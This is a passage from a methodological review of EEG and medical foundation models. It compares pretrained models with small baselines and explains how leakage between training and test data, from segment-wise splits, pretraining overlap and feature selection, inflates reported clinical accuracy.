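Pretrained models won clearly on the two datasets with more than a thousand training samples. The epilepsy result may be partly inflated, because BENDR and Neuro-GPT were pretrained on the Temple University Hospital archive, the source of the epilepsy recordings. With 270 training samples or fewer, the pretrained models won by a few points on two diagnoses and lost by more on the other two. In EEG-Arena, too, pretraining helped more as the labelled data grew.

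The results in the bottom half of the table are very uncertain because the test sets are small. The test set for obsessive-compulsive disorder has five patients and six controls, so one more correct patient would raise balanced accuracy by 10 points, while the pretrained model leads by only 2.3. LaBraM's score on brain injury had a standard deviation of 17 points across seeds. The 177 brain-injury samples came from only 62 people, so the 28 test samples probably represent fewer than 28 independent cases. Kastrati and colleagues attribute the pretrained models' losses on brain injury to their high capacity, which is plausible, but the results are too uncertain to confirm it.

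Depression gives a more favourable result. Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-dimensional Framework for Evaluating Generalization in EEG Foundation Models*, used a public dataset of 34 patients with depression and 30 healthy controls. They trained on between 40 and 640 ten-second windows, and tested on people outside the training set in a five-fold cross-validation. The pretrained models were LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain, a nine-million-parameter model that groups electrodes by brain region. Averaging the three gives these balanced accuracies:

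| Training windows | EEGNet from scratch | Linear probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 49.1% | 64.2% | 61.4% |
| 80 | 56.2% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| 160 | 66.2% | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| 320 | 78.1% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
| 640 | 84.6% | 84.1% | 86.2% |

With 40 windows, less than seven minutes of EEG, EEGNet was at chance and the linear probes were 15 points ahead. By 640 windows this advantage had almost disappeared. In this experiment pretraining helped most when labels were scarcest, the opposite of EEG-Arena's result. Different methods may explain some of the disagreement, since Kommineni and colleagues froze the encoder or used LoRA, while EEG-Arena's comparison updated every weight. Scores from the smallest training sets also varied widely, with standard deviations of 9 to 19 points between folds.

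This still mainly tests how well the model learns from few windows. The paper doesn't report how many people supplied the 40 windows. If the researchers drew them from all of the roughly 50 training participants, the model had about as many people to learn from as in the full experiment, but on average less than one window per person.

Kommineni and colleagues did limit the number of people in two other experiments, on sleep staging and imagined movement. They trained on one, two or four people and kept the total number of windows fixed. For sleep staging they compared CSBrain with a 20,000-parameter version of EEGNet, using the ratio

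(CSBrain's score − chance) / (EEGNet's score − chance)

With 240 windows, about two hours of sleep, the pretrained model's score above chance was 2.9 times EEGNet's with a linear probe and 3.1 times with LoRA. With 1,920 windows, the ratios fell to 1.1 and 1.3. These ratios can exaggerate the benefit of pretraining when the baseline is near chance, because the denominator is small. If chance is 20%, scores of 38% and 26% give a ratio of 3 but differ by 12 points. On imagined movement, the pretrained model did worse than EEGNet at every dataset size.

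The number of people made little difference in either experiment once the number of windows was fixed. That seems to conflict with Bomatter and Gouk's finding that more people help, but sleep staging was the exception in their results too. Neither experiment tested diagnosis, so they don't show that four patients would be enough for it.

### Linear probe, LoRA or full fine-tuning

Kommineni and colleagues also compared the three adaptation methods on six complete datasets. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of LaBraM, CBraMod and CSBrain, with the 20,000-parameter EEGNet for comparison.

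| Task | People | EEGNet | Linear probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 64 | 85.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Sleep stages | 78 | 71.6% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Clinical EEG events | 370 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Imagined movement | 109 | 61.9% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| Imagined movement | 9 | 58.1% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Response to an error | 26 | 64.9% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

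On the depression task, the three methods were within two points of each other, so full fine-tuning gained almost nothing. On the other five tasks, full fine-tuning was best on average, and linear probes were 3 to 12 points worse.

The depression result may mean that pretrained features already contain what distinguishes the two groups. It may also mean that 64 people are too few for a model to learn better features than the ones it started with. *The Identity Trap* also found little difference between full fine-tuning and a linear probe on new people.

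LoRA at rank 4 trained 2% to 4% of the weights and usually closed most of the gap between a linear probe and full fine-tuning, but the result depended on the model. CSBrain did at least as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, while LaBraM with LoRA was hardly better than a linear probe on most of them. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters without lowering scores, and that it generally worked best when applied to several parts of the network at once.

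The linear probes here were large because Kommineni and colleagues did not average the features over patches. On the depression data, each probe had about 76,000 trainable weights, more than two of the three EEGNet versions had.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar overall result with more models. Full fine-tuning was significantly better than linear probing for nine of their 12 pretrained models. CBraMod did better with full fine-tuning in 23 of 25 combinations of dataset and test setting. Only EEGPT did significantly better with a frozen encoder, which agrees with the losses Kokate and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned it.

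Full fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for medical images. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification*, Wu and Papież (2025) adapted 12 pretrained image models, most of them trained on everyday photographs, to MedMNIST, a collection of 12 standardised medical image datasets. The best fully fine-tuned model was more accurate than the best linear probe on every dataset.

The advantage of full fine-tuning over a linear probe varied a lot. For DINO, a model pretrained by self-distillation, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on retinal scans from 73.8% to 92.4%, but on breast ultrasound images, one of the smallest datasets in the collection, only from 88.2% to 88.5%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the linear probe was slightly better, at 92.4% against 91.6%. The comparison slightly favours full fine-tuning, because its reported results are the best of three learning rates,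 while the probe used a single setting.

Wu and Papież then cut the training data for classifying skin lesions to between 20 and 600 images per class. Accuracy rose steeply with more images for both methods and nearly all the models, and they conclude that adapting these models from a few examples is still difficult. These are counts of images, and the number of patients may differ. The study compares ways of using a pretrained model but includes no networks trained from random weights, so it can't measure how much pretraining helps.

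The researchers also compared their results with published scores for three models pretrained on medical data. On skin lesions, the medical models scored 71.9%, 72.3% and 86.6%, against 92.0% for the best model pretrained on general images. The medical models were trained with a different procedure, which could explain much of the gap.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The choice of learning rate alone could decide whether full fine-tuning or linear probing appears to work better. An earlier study of MedMNIST by Doerrich and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and concluded that self-supervised models such as DINO improve with linear probing but not always with full fine-tuning. Wu and Papież found that 0.00001 was usually best for this type of network. On skin lesions, DINO's accuracy after full fine-tuning was 81.3% in the earlier study and 89.4% in theirs, while its linear probe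 scored 84.9%. A benchmark that uses one learning rate for every model is likely to underestimate some of them.

**Strength of the baseline.** Two of the EEG benchmarks used the same recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement, and both tested on each person after training on the others. Liu and colleagues measured 53.0% for CBraMod and 45.0% for EEGNet. Kommineni and colleagues measured 56.2% and 55.0%, and two larger versions of EEGNet, with 20,000 and 110,000 parameters instead of the standard 4,000, beat CBraMod. CBraMod's score differed by three points between the studies and EEGNet's by ten.

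One known difference between the studies is that Liu and colleagues trained on only one of each person's two recording sessions. If that is the cause, the pretrained model handled the smaller training set better, as expected. But the studies also prepared the signals differently and stopped training at different points, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

Pretrained models did relatively well on sleep, depression and abnormal recordings, and relatively badly on imagined movements and brief responses to an event. Kommineni and colleagues suggest that the one-second patches most EEG models use are too coarse to capture events lasting a fraction of a second. Pretraining also uses long stretches of signal. But Liu and colleagues found pretrained models ahead on the three movement datasets, so task type doesn't fully explain the results.

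The largest disagreement between studies is on sleep staging, where LaBraM scored 19.2% in *EEG-Bench* (chance was about 17%) but 72.9% after full fine-tuning in the study by Kommineni and colleagues. Classical methods in *EEG-Bench* scored 65% to 67% on the same recordings, so the signal contained the information needed. The recordings had only three channels, and none matched a channel that BENDR or Neuro-GPT had seen in pretraining, so *EEG-Bench* had to assign them to arbitrary inputs for those two models. LaBraM accepts more channel layouts but had not seen these channels either. A different way of feeding in the channels might have given a very different score, so LaBraM's low score is weak evidence about pretraining itself.

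In EEG-Arena, models that accept any electrode layout scored higher than models with a fixed layout at most of the electrode counts tested. On the depression data, reducing the cap from 19 electrodes to five slightly raised the score of a linear probe on LaBraM, to 89.7%, but lowered the score of a probe on CSBrain from 88.0% to 78.3%. The small EEGNet stayed at about 85%.

LaBraM's balanced accuracy on the Temple dataset of normal and abnormal recordings was 83.8% in *EEG-Bench* and 76.2% in *EEG-FM-Compass*. *EEG-Bench* averaged LaBraM's features over each whole recording, about 23 minutes, while *EEG-FM-Compass* used only the first three minutes. This may explain part of the gap, because an abnormality that appears only now and then is easier to catch in 23 minutes than in three. The two papers also divided the patients differently.

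Kommineni and colleagues report that pretrained models improved the classification of clinical EEG events such as epileptic discharges, but the result depends on the metric. LaBraM had a balanced accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 53.3% for the best small network. In their full results, however, the 20,000-parameter EEGNet scored 54.3% on macro-F1, which also penalises false alarms for each type of event, and LaBraM scored 53.0%. LaBraM found more of the rare events but raised more false alarms, so whether pretraining helped on this task depends on how much false alarms matter compared with missed events.

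## What happens when the same patient is in both training and test data?

A segment-wise split randomly assigns the segments of each recording to the training and test sets, so nearly everyone ends up in both. A model can then score almost perfectly by recognising people, without learning anything about the disease. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's data in the same set. Switching to a subject-wise split on the same recordings often lowers accuracy by 20 points or more, sometimes to chance.

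### A toy example with six people

Suppose researchers record six people, three with a disease and three without, and cut each recording into ten segments. In each segment they measure the frequency at which the person's 10 Hz brain rhythm is strongest. In this invented example, the frequency differs between people, but all ten of a person's segments lie within 0.05 Hz of the value in the table.

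| Person | Diagnosis | Peak frequency | Closest other person | Prediction when this person is held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | patient | 8.3 Hz | Ben | healthy (wrong) |
| Ben | healthy | 8.7 Hz | Ana | patient (wrong) |
| Carl | healthy | 9.3 Hz | Ben | healthy (right) |
| Dina | patient | 10.2 Hz | Eva | patient (right) |
| Eva | patient | 10.6 Hz | Dina | patient (right) |
| Finn | healthy | 11.2 Hz | Eva | patient (wrong) |

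The frequency is unrelated to the disease, since both groups average 9.7 Hz. The model simply gives each test segment the diagnosis of the training segment with the closest frequency.

With a segment-wise split, the test goes like this:

1. The researchers shuffle the 60 segments and put 48 in the training set and 12 in the test set. Ana has about eight segments in training and two in the test.
2. The model receives one of Ana's test segments, with a peak at 8.32 Hz. The closest training segments are Ana's own, because Ben's are about 0.4 Hz away.
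3. Ana's training segments carry the label "patient", so the model outputs "patient", which is right.
4. The same happens with every other test segment, and the model scores 100%.

With a subject-wise split, the researchers hold out all of Ana's segments. The closest training segments are now Ben's, so the model outputs "healthy" and is wrong. Holding out each person in turn gives three right answers out of six, the accuracy expected by chance.

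The segment-wise score in this example is 100% for all 20 ways of choosing which three of the six people are the patients.

Real EEG has a similar structure. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found that samples in three datasets varied significantly less within a person than between people. On a two-dimensional map of the signal features, each person's samples formed a tight cluster, while the patient and control groups overlapped.

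*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* tested the shortcut on a depression dataset. The researchers trained a classifier only to identify the person each segment came from, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named. This recovered the diagnoses with an AUROC of 1.000. An ordinary classifier trained on the diagnoses scored 0.9996 on segments under a segment-wise split and 0.939 under a subject-wise split. The inflation was small here because the classifier also did well on new people.

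### Alzheimer's disease and seizures

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the inflation by training the same network under both splits. They used recordings from a memory clinic in California: 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut each resting recording into two-second segments and used ten-fold cross-validation. They copied the network, a small convolutional one, unchanged from an earlier study.

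Accuracy was 99.8% with the segment-wise split (interval 99.1 to 100.0) and 53.0% with the subject-wise split (43.1 to 64.8), which is indistinguishable from chance. The Alzheimer's patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, so a network that had learned only signs of age might have beaten chance on the subject-wise split, but this one did not.

This network failed on these patients, but other models do better on other data. On the 65 people from Thessaloniki, *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* measured balanced accuracies of 75% to 81% for pretrained models under a subject-wise split. The comparison group was healthy, which probably makes the task easier than separating Alzheimer's patients from other visitors to a memory clinic.

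The second experiment used the Siena seizure dataset, with 14 epilepsy patients. A different published network classified 1.5-second segments as seizure or non-seizure. Its accuracy was 79.1% with a segment-wise split and 65.1% with a subject-wise split.

Brookshire and colleagues checked 63 studies published since 2018 that applied deep learning to EEG to identify a psychiatric or neurological condition. Only 17 clearly kept each person's recordings in either the training or the test data. Another 39 used segment-wise splits, three used both kinds of split in different analyses, and four were unclear.

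The figure of 39 may be somewhat high. The reviewers counted a paper as segment-wise if it described cutting recordings into segments but did not mention splitting by person, and some of those teams may have split correctly. The reviewers also counted studies that trained a separate model for each patient, which can be a legitimate design. Their search was also not exhaustive. Even so, readers of most of these papers cannot tell whether the reported accuracy applies to new patients.

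### Four audits from 2026

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) repeated the comparison on two public EEG datasets. One has 121 children, 61 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who counted cartoon characters during the recording. The other has 149 adults at rest, 100 with Parkinson's disease. The classifier, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), used simple features such as the power in each frequency band. Its balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% on ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% on Parkinson's disease.

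Leakage also made the scores look more reliable. The ADHD score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across ten segment-wise splits and 15 points across the eight subject-wise folds. Every segment-wise split has nearly the same people in training and test data, so the score barely changes, while each subject-wise fold tests a different group of about 15 children.

In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026) tested six models on the same 121 children. The first three in the table use the power in five frequency bands, and the other three are neural networks that take the EEG signal itself as input.

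| Model | Segment-wise accuracy | Subject-wise accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 |
| Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 72.5% | 65.7% | 6.9 |
| Recurrent network | 65.3% | 61.6% | 3.7 |
| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 |

The convolutional network ranked first on new children, but anyone choosing a model from the segment-wise split would have picked the support vector machine, which ranked first there.

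Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-made frequency features are very vulnerable to leakage and that convolutional networks trained on the raw signal are not. The table supports this for one network on one dataset. But in Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's experiment, leakage inflated the accuracy of a convolutional network that also took the raw signal by 47 points. The length of training may explain the difference. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman stopped when the validation loss no longer improved, possibly before the network had memorised the children, whereas Brookshire and colleagues always trained for 70 passes through the data.

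The convolutional network's lead on new children is also less impressive than it looks, because its AUROC was 0.72, the same as the support vector machine's, and it wrongly labelled 47% of the segments from healthy children as ADHD.

The two ADHD audits use the same children, so they count as one cohort. Their best scores on new children are close, at 72.7% accuracy here and 73.2% balanced accuracy for the best of Aggul's neural networks. Published accuracies for ADHD detection from EEG are often above 90%.

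The same error affects voice recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used a public dataset of 195 recordings from 24 people with Parkinson's disease and eight healthy controls. They trained the same penalised logistic regression under both splits and pooled its predictions across all folds. AUROC was 0.892 with the segment-wise split and 0.693 with the subject-wise split, a difference of 0.200 (interval 0.087 to 0.330). The recordings seem to carry some information about the disease, but much less than one would infer from the segment-wise AUROC.

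Because there are only eight controls, the subject-wise score depends on how the researchers group people into folds. One fixed grouping gave an average AUROC of 0.780. Averaging over many groupings helps, but Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that a common way of doing this fails without warning. GroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn library, assigns people to folds by how many recordings they have, so shuffling the rows of the data and repeating the split ten times produces the same grouping ten times.

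They also tried to predict the severity of each patient's Parkinson's disease, using 5,875 voice recordings from 42 patients. They measured R², the share of the variation in severity that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse. R² was 0.105 with a segment-wise split and −0.037 with a subject-wise split, so the model did no better than guessing the average for new patients. It relied most on age, which helps identify a patient but hardly changes between recordings.

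The measured inflation was smaller for leukaemia images. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people. Splitting the images at random rather than by person raised AUROC by about 0.04. Albzour measured this only for simple classifiers trained on frozen features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. These classifiers have less capacity to memorise people than a fully fine-tuned network, so 0.04 may understate the inflation in studies that fine-tune. The best fully fine-tuned network reached an AUROC of 0.882 on 28 people who were not in its training data, whereas papers often report near-perfect scores on this dataset.

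### A foundation model and chronic stress

Pretraining does not protect a model from this problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Theory to Application*, fully fine-tuned LaBraM to detect stress in 18 graduate students in Taiwan. They kept 82 recordings of about five minutes each, 19 of them from sessions in which the student's questionnaire showed elevated stress. They split the data into training, validation and test sets by recording rather than by student. All the segments from one recording stayed together, but each student had four or five recordings on average, so most students in the test set probably had other recordings in the training set.

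The paper's headline balanced accuracy of 90.47% came from the best of four random splits. The others scored 87.05%, 87.01% and 66.84%. Each test set held about eight recordings, only two of them with elevated stress.

*The Identity Trap*, which shares an author with the stress study, tested LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on the same dataset with a subject-wise split. Their balanced accuracies were between 43% and 50% with both linear probing and full fine-tuning. The best of the small networks, EEGNet, scored 54.5%. None of the models could usefully detect stress in a new student.

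Having the same students in the training and test data is the most likely cause of most of the gap between 90% and 43–50%. In the second study, 14 of the 17 students had the same label in all their recordings, so recognising the student was enough to get the label right. Part of the gap has other causes. The four original splits average 82.8%, so choosing the best one added almost eight points. The two studies also cleaned the signals differently, kept different numbers of recordings, and scored different units (five-second segments in one and whole recordings in the other).

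Because of the leak, the stress study also can't show whether pretraining helped LaBraM to detect stress or to recognise the students. The model averaged 81.0% with pretrained weights and 53.8% with random weights, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that pretraining supplies knowledge that a small dataset cannot. But pretrained EEG features are also very good at identifying people, and a split that puts the same students in training and test data rewards that ability.

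### Why the kind of label matters

A model that can identify every person but has learned nothing else does best by giving all of a person's segments that person's most common label. When the label is a diagnosis, as in the toy example, this scores 100% because all of a person's segments have the same label.

In Brookshire and colleagues' seizure data, each patient contributed equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure recording, so a model that only recognised patients would score 50%. The network therefore had to learn something about seizures to reach 79.1%, and the 14-point inflation must have come from a different kind of leakage.

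The result may be inflated because the network learned what a seizure looks like in each particular patient, which does not help with anyone else. It may also have learned individual seizures. The dataset has only 47 seizures, which last about a minute on average, so each yields around 40 segments. A segment-wise split puts some of a seizure's segments in the training set and others in the test set.

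The inflation was 47 points for Alzheimer's disease and 14 for seizures, but the two experiments used different networks and different numbers of people, as well as different types of label.

Having the same person in training and test data can greatly inflate accuracy even when everyone has every label. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a random forest to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone motion sensors. All 30 people in the dataset did all six activities. With data from only two people, the error rate was 2% under a segment-wise split, which puts the same people in training and test data, and 27% under a subject-wise split, which keeps them separate. With all 30 people, the segment-wise error was still about 2%, while the subject-wise error fell to between 7% and 9%. Adding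 people lowers the subject-wise error because the training set is more likely to include someone who moves like the person in the test.

### When may a split share people?

Saeb and colleagues proposed a general rule, that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as future patients will. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs a test on new people. To check that the subject-wise score is the right one for this purpose, they simulated people whose measurements follow

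measurement = a × disease + b × person + c × segment + noise

The disease term is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person term is a random value that stays the same across all of a person's segments, and the segment term changes with each segment. A larger b makes people more distinctive, so a new person is harder to diagnose and a known one is easier to recognise. The researchers compared both error estimates with the true error on ten more simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close, but the segment-wise estimate was far too low, especially with few people.

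They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them used segment-wise splits. The median error was 5.6% in the segment-wise papers and 13% in those with subject-wise splits. The two groups of papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The papers with segment-wise splits received about as many citations as the others.

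*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about the study, published in the same journal. Max Little, who had reviewed the study, argued that subject-wise splits can make a model look worse than it is. If each person's data form their own cluster, holding out a person removes part of the pattern the model needs to learn. The model then underfits, and some of the gap between the two scores comes from underfitting rather than leakage. He also noted that changing the split does not remove other misleading differences between the groups. If all the healthy people are younger than the patients, a model can score well on a subject-wise test by detecting age.

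The disagreement is mostly about where future measurements will come from. In Little's statistical model, new measurements come from the same clusters, which in practice means from people already in the dataset. A diagnostic tool will be used on new people, so it will face the mismatch that Little objects to. Saeb and colleagues replied that in a small enough cohort, a segment-wise test would let researchers diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

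Given Little's argument, a low subject-wise score can mean either that the recordings contain no sign of the disease or that the cohort is too small to show how the disease varies between people.

Both sides accept that some tools should learn from the people they will be used on, such as a seizure detector calibrated to its owner or an app that tracks whether one patient's symptoms are getting worse. Gaël Varoquaux, the study's other reviewer, wrote that researchers testing such a tool should hold out future measurements instead of whole people.

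Suppose a patient wears a sensor for 30 days. In a fair test, the model trains on days 1 to 20 and is tested on days 21 to 30. A random split would test the model on day 16 after training it on days 15 and 17, but a model in use has no future data to train on, as Saeb and colleagues also pointed out in their reply. A random split of the segments is therefore wrong even for a personal model. Keeping all segments from a seizure or episode on the same side of the split also makes sense, because they resemble each other.

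Studies of personal models don't always train only on days before the test day. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review of phone and wearable studies in pregnancy and after birth, describes one that built a model for each participant and tested it with repeated ten-fold cross-validation. That method normally shuffles the days, so the training data would include days after the test day. Two other studies in the review pooled all participants' days and split them at random.

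Brookshire and colleagues point out that a personal seizure detector needs a large set of labelled recordings from each new patient before it can work. For a diagnosis that does not change, such as Alzheimer's disease, a personal model has no use, because anyone who can label the patient's first recording already knows the diagnosis.

### A test for identity confounding

Identity confounding means that a model predicts the label from features that identify the person. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, designed a test that measures how much of it a segment-wise score contains. The test is a negative control, an analysis that should fail if the model has really learned the disease. It works as follows:

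1. Split the segments at random into training and test sets, as the original study did.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of a person's segments get the same new label. Ana may become "healthy", and she is then healthy in both the training and test sets.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and calculate its AUROC on the test set, again using the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, and plot the scores.

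Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the recordings and the disease but leaves people as recognisable as before. If the model can't recognise people, the AUROCs from the shuffled labels centre on 0.5. If they centre well above 0.5, the model is recognising people, and the distance from 0.5 shows how much this raises the AUROC. The researchers then compare these scores with the AUROC from the real labels. If the real AUROC is higher than nearly all of them, the model has also learned something about the disease.

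In the toy example, the model scores 1.0 with the real labels and with every shuffle of them, so the test shows that it identifies people perfectly but gives no evidence of a disease signal.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For 22 people who had each made at least 100 voice recordings, the scores from shuffled labels centred on an AUROC of 0.95. The score from the real labels fell in the middle of these scores, so the detector, despite its high score, had learned little or nothing beyond who was speaking. In a screen-tapping task, the real score was in the upper tail of the shuffled ones, which suggests some signal from the disease. The shuffled scores fell as the groups grew, since more people are harder to tell apart, but they stayed above the chance level of 0.5 even with 240 people in the voice task and 290 in the tapping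 task.

Underfitting, which Little raised as an objection, can't explain a score of 0.95 on shuffled labels, because those labels contain no disease pattern for a model to miss. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did see signs of underfitting in their subject-wise results, and they recommend recruiting more people to address it.

In this form, the test works only if each person has a single label, so it would not suit the seizure data. It also requires retraining the model for every shuffle. Each fine-tuning run in the stress study took about two hours, so 1,000 shuffles would take about 83 days on the same graphics card. A linear probe on stored features is much faster to retrain. The test does not estimate accuracy on new patients, which still requires a subject-wise split.

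A quicker check is to train the model to identify each participant. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with movement data before running the permutation test, and the classifiers identified every participant perfectly. This result shows that a model could use identity as a shortcut, and the permutation test then shows how much that could raise the score.

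Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, adapts the shuffling test to studies that already use a subject-wise split. Alve tests whether the score is better than chance, given everything the researchers tried before reporting it. This involves shuffling the diagnoses among people and rerunning the whole analysis each time, including the choice among eight candidate models. A model that detected depression from the wrist movements of 55 people had an AUROC of 0.928, which was clearly better than chance (p = 0.005). Another model, which used phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had depression, had an AUROC of 0.636, which was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.17).

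## How else can test data leak into a model?

A subject-wise split prevents a model from being tested on people it trained on, but only within the labelled dataset. Information about the test patients can still reach the model earlier, when developers pretrain the encoder, or later, when researchers select features or choose which version of the model to report. Some of these leaks can make a model that performs at chance appear nearly perfect, while others barely change its score.

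### Overlap with the pretraining data

Researchers who fine-tune a model usually split only their own labelled data. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points out that splitting this data by person does not keep people in the test set out of the pretraining data. For its own experiments, the study pretrained on the Temple University Hospital archive after removing every recording that belonged to an evaluation dataset.

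Many released models were not handled this way. BIOT's developers pretrained one released checkpoint on six EEG collections, including the training portion of CHB-MIT, a public set of seizure recordings from 23 children in Boston. When *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) tested that checkpoint on CHB-MIT, the checkpoint had already been trained on 20 of the 24 case folders, including their seizure labels. Those folders held 88.6% of the test examples, so BIOT's score there is weak evidence of how well it works on new patients.

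*NOMAD-EEG* (2026) lists which public test datasets overlap with the pretraining data of each model it compares. The table shows the four models that recur in this literature, with CHB-MIT added for BIOT.

| Model | Overlap with public test datasets |
|---|---|
| BIOT (six-dataset checkpoint) | Training portions of CHB-MIT and of Temple's abnormal-recording and EEG-event datasets |
| LaBraM | Temple's seizure and epilepsy datasets, Siena, and a large imagined-movement dataset |
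| CBraMod | The Temple archive, the source of all four Temple datasets above |
| REVE | The Temple archive and Siena, after removal of the abnormal-recording, EEG-event and imagined-movement datasets |

Most of this overlap is in unlabelled data, and its effect is less clear. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of a test patient's recording never had access to the diagnosis, but it may still produce better features for that patient than for one who was not in its training data.

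Two studies outside medicine found that including test data in pretraining had little effect on test scores. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) pretrained language models on the text of a test set without its labels, and found no measurable inflation compared with pretraining on other text. *EVA-02* (2023) pretrained an image model on 38 million images that included 15,000 of the 20,000 images in one evaluation set. The overlap had little impact on the final score, but it was only 0.04% of the pretraining data. The effect could be larger for EEG, because EEG pretraining sets are much smaller and EEG features identify people very well.

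Pathology offers a more direct test. Many pathology encoders learned from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour data that is also the source of many benchmarks. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 encoders, nine of them pretrained on data that included TCGA. For each tissue tile they measured two distances in the encoder's feature space:

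- **a** is the distance to the nearest tiles with the same tissue type from a different hospital.
- **b** is the distance to the nearest tiles with a different tissue type from the same hospital.

The robustness margin is (b − a) / (b + a). It is positive when tissue type matters more than hospital, as it should.

Midnight-12k, an encoder pretrained only on TCGA, had a median margin of 0.40 on a TCGA benchmark, compared with 0.16 for the runner-up. It came seventh on Camelyon, a lymph-node dataset that few encoders trained on. This looks like an effect of overlap between pretraining and test data, so Grisi and colleagues checked it on an oesophageal cancer dataset with tiles from both TCGA and other sources.

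The ratio b/a was 2.5 times as high for Midnight-12k on the TCGA tiles as on the other tiles. But it was also higher for every other encoder, including one pretrained on everyday photographs (1.21 times), so the TCGA tiles are probably easier to group by tissue. The median factor was 1.36 for the nine encoders pretrained on TCGA and 1.26 for the other 11. Midnight-12k also kept its lead on the tiles from outside TCGA, with a margin of 0.60 against 0.44 for the runner-up. Grisi and colleagues conclude that overlap increased the lead but did not create it. The margin describes the features and doesn't measure how much overlap inflates diagnostic accuracy.

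Overlap matters more when the training data include text about the patient. Vision-language models answer written questions about a slide, and train on slides paired with reports or with questions and answers. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) matched patient identifiers across eight training collections and four TCGA-based test sets. One collection, WSI-Bench, contained 92.3% of the patients in one test set and all of those in another. Zhang and colleagues report that a published model did better on the overlapping patients than on the others.

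Overlap is hard to detect without a list of the pretraining data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried four detection methods in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*. One flagged 19.8% of the images in a radiology benchmark as near matches for figures in medical articles, and a stricter version flagged 4.2%. The researchers inspected all 20 images flagged by the stricter version, and almost every match was the same kind of scan from a different patient. Two other methods gave the same warning signs for BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical benchmarks.

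The dependable remedies are to exclude evaluation data before pretraining and to publish the list of recordings used. Researchers who only fine-tune can choose a test dataset from outside the pretraining archives. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) did this for the tasks it added, because five of the six models it evaluated had Temple recordings in their pretraining data.

### Feature selection on all the data

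Medical datasets often have far more measurements than patients, so researchers select a subset of the measurements. If they choose the ones that differ most between patients and controls, and include the test set in that comparison, the chosen measurements will separate patients from controls in the test set partly because they were selected to do so.

For example, one public blood dataset has 22,277 measurements of gene activity from each of 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 controls. Even if no measurement was related to the disease, about 22 would differ between the groups at p < 0.001 by chance. Those differences would hold in these 59 people, including any later used as the test set, but not in other people.

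Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on this dataset. When they chose the 50 most different measurements using all 59 people and then cross-validated a penalised logistic regression, its AUROC was 0.998. When they repeated the selection inside each training fold, the AUROC was 0.711, a difference of 0.287 (interval 0.096 to 0.477).

Selecting the measurements that vary most, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUROC, which was 0.502 with selection on everyone and 0.518 with selection inside the folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the labels cause the leak. They are very likely right, but this comparison is weak evidence because the classifier performed at chance either way, leaving no signal for a leak to exaggerate.

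A small set of features can still work when it is selected correctly. The researchers also used a random forest to rank measurements inside each training fold and kept the best 50. This gave an AUROC of 0.811 on the held-out people, compared with 0.844 for a random forest using 1,000 measurements, a difference well within the uncertainty for 59 people.

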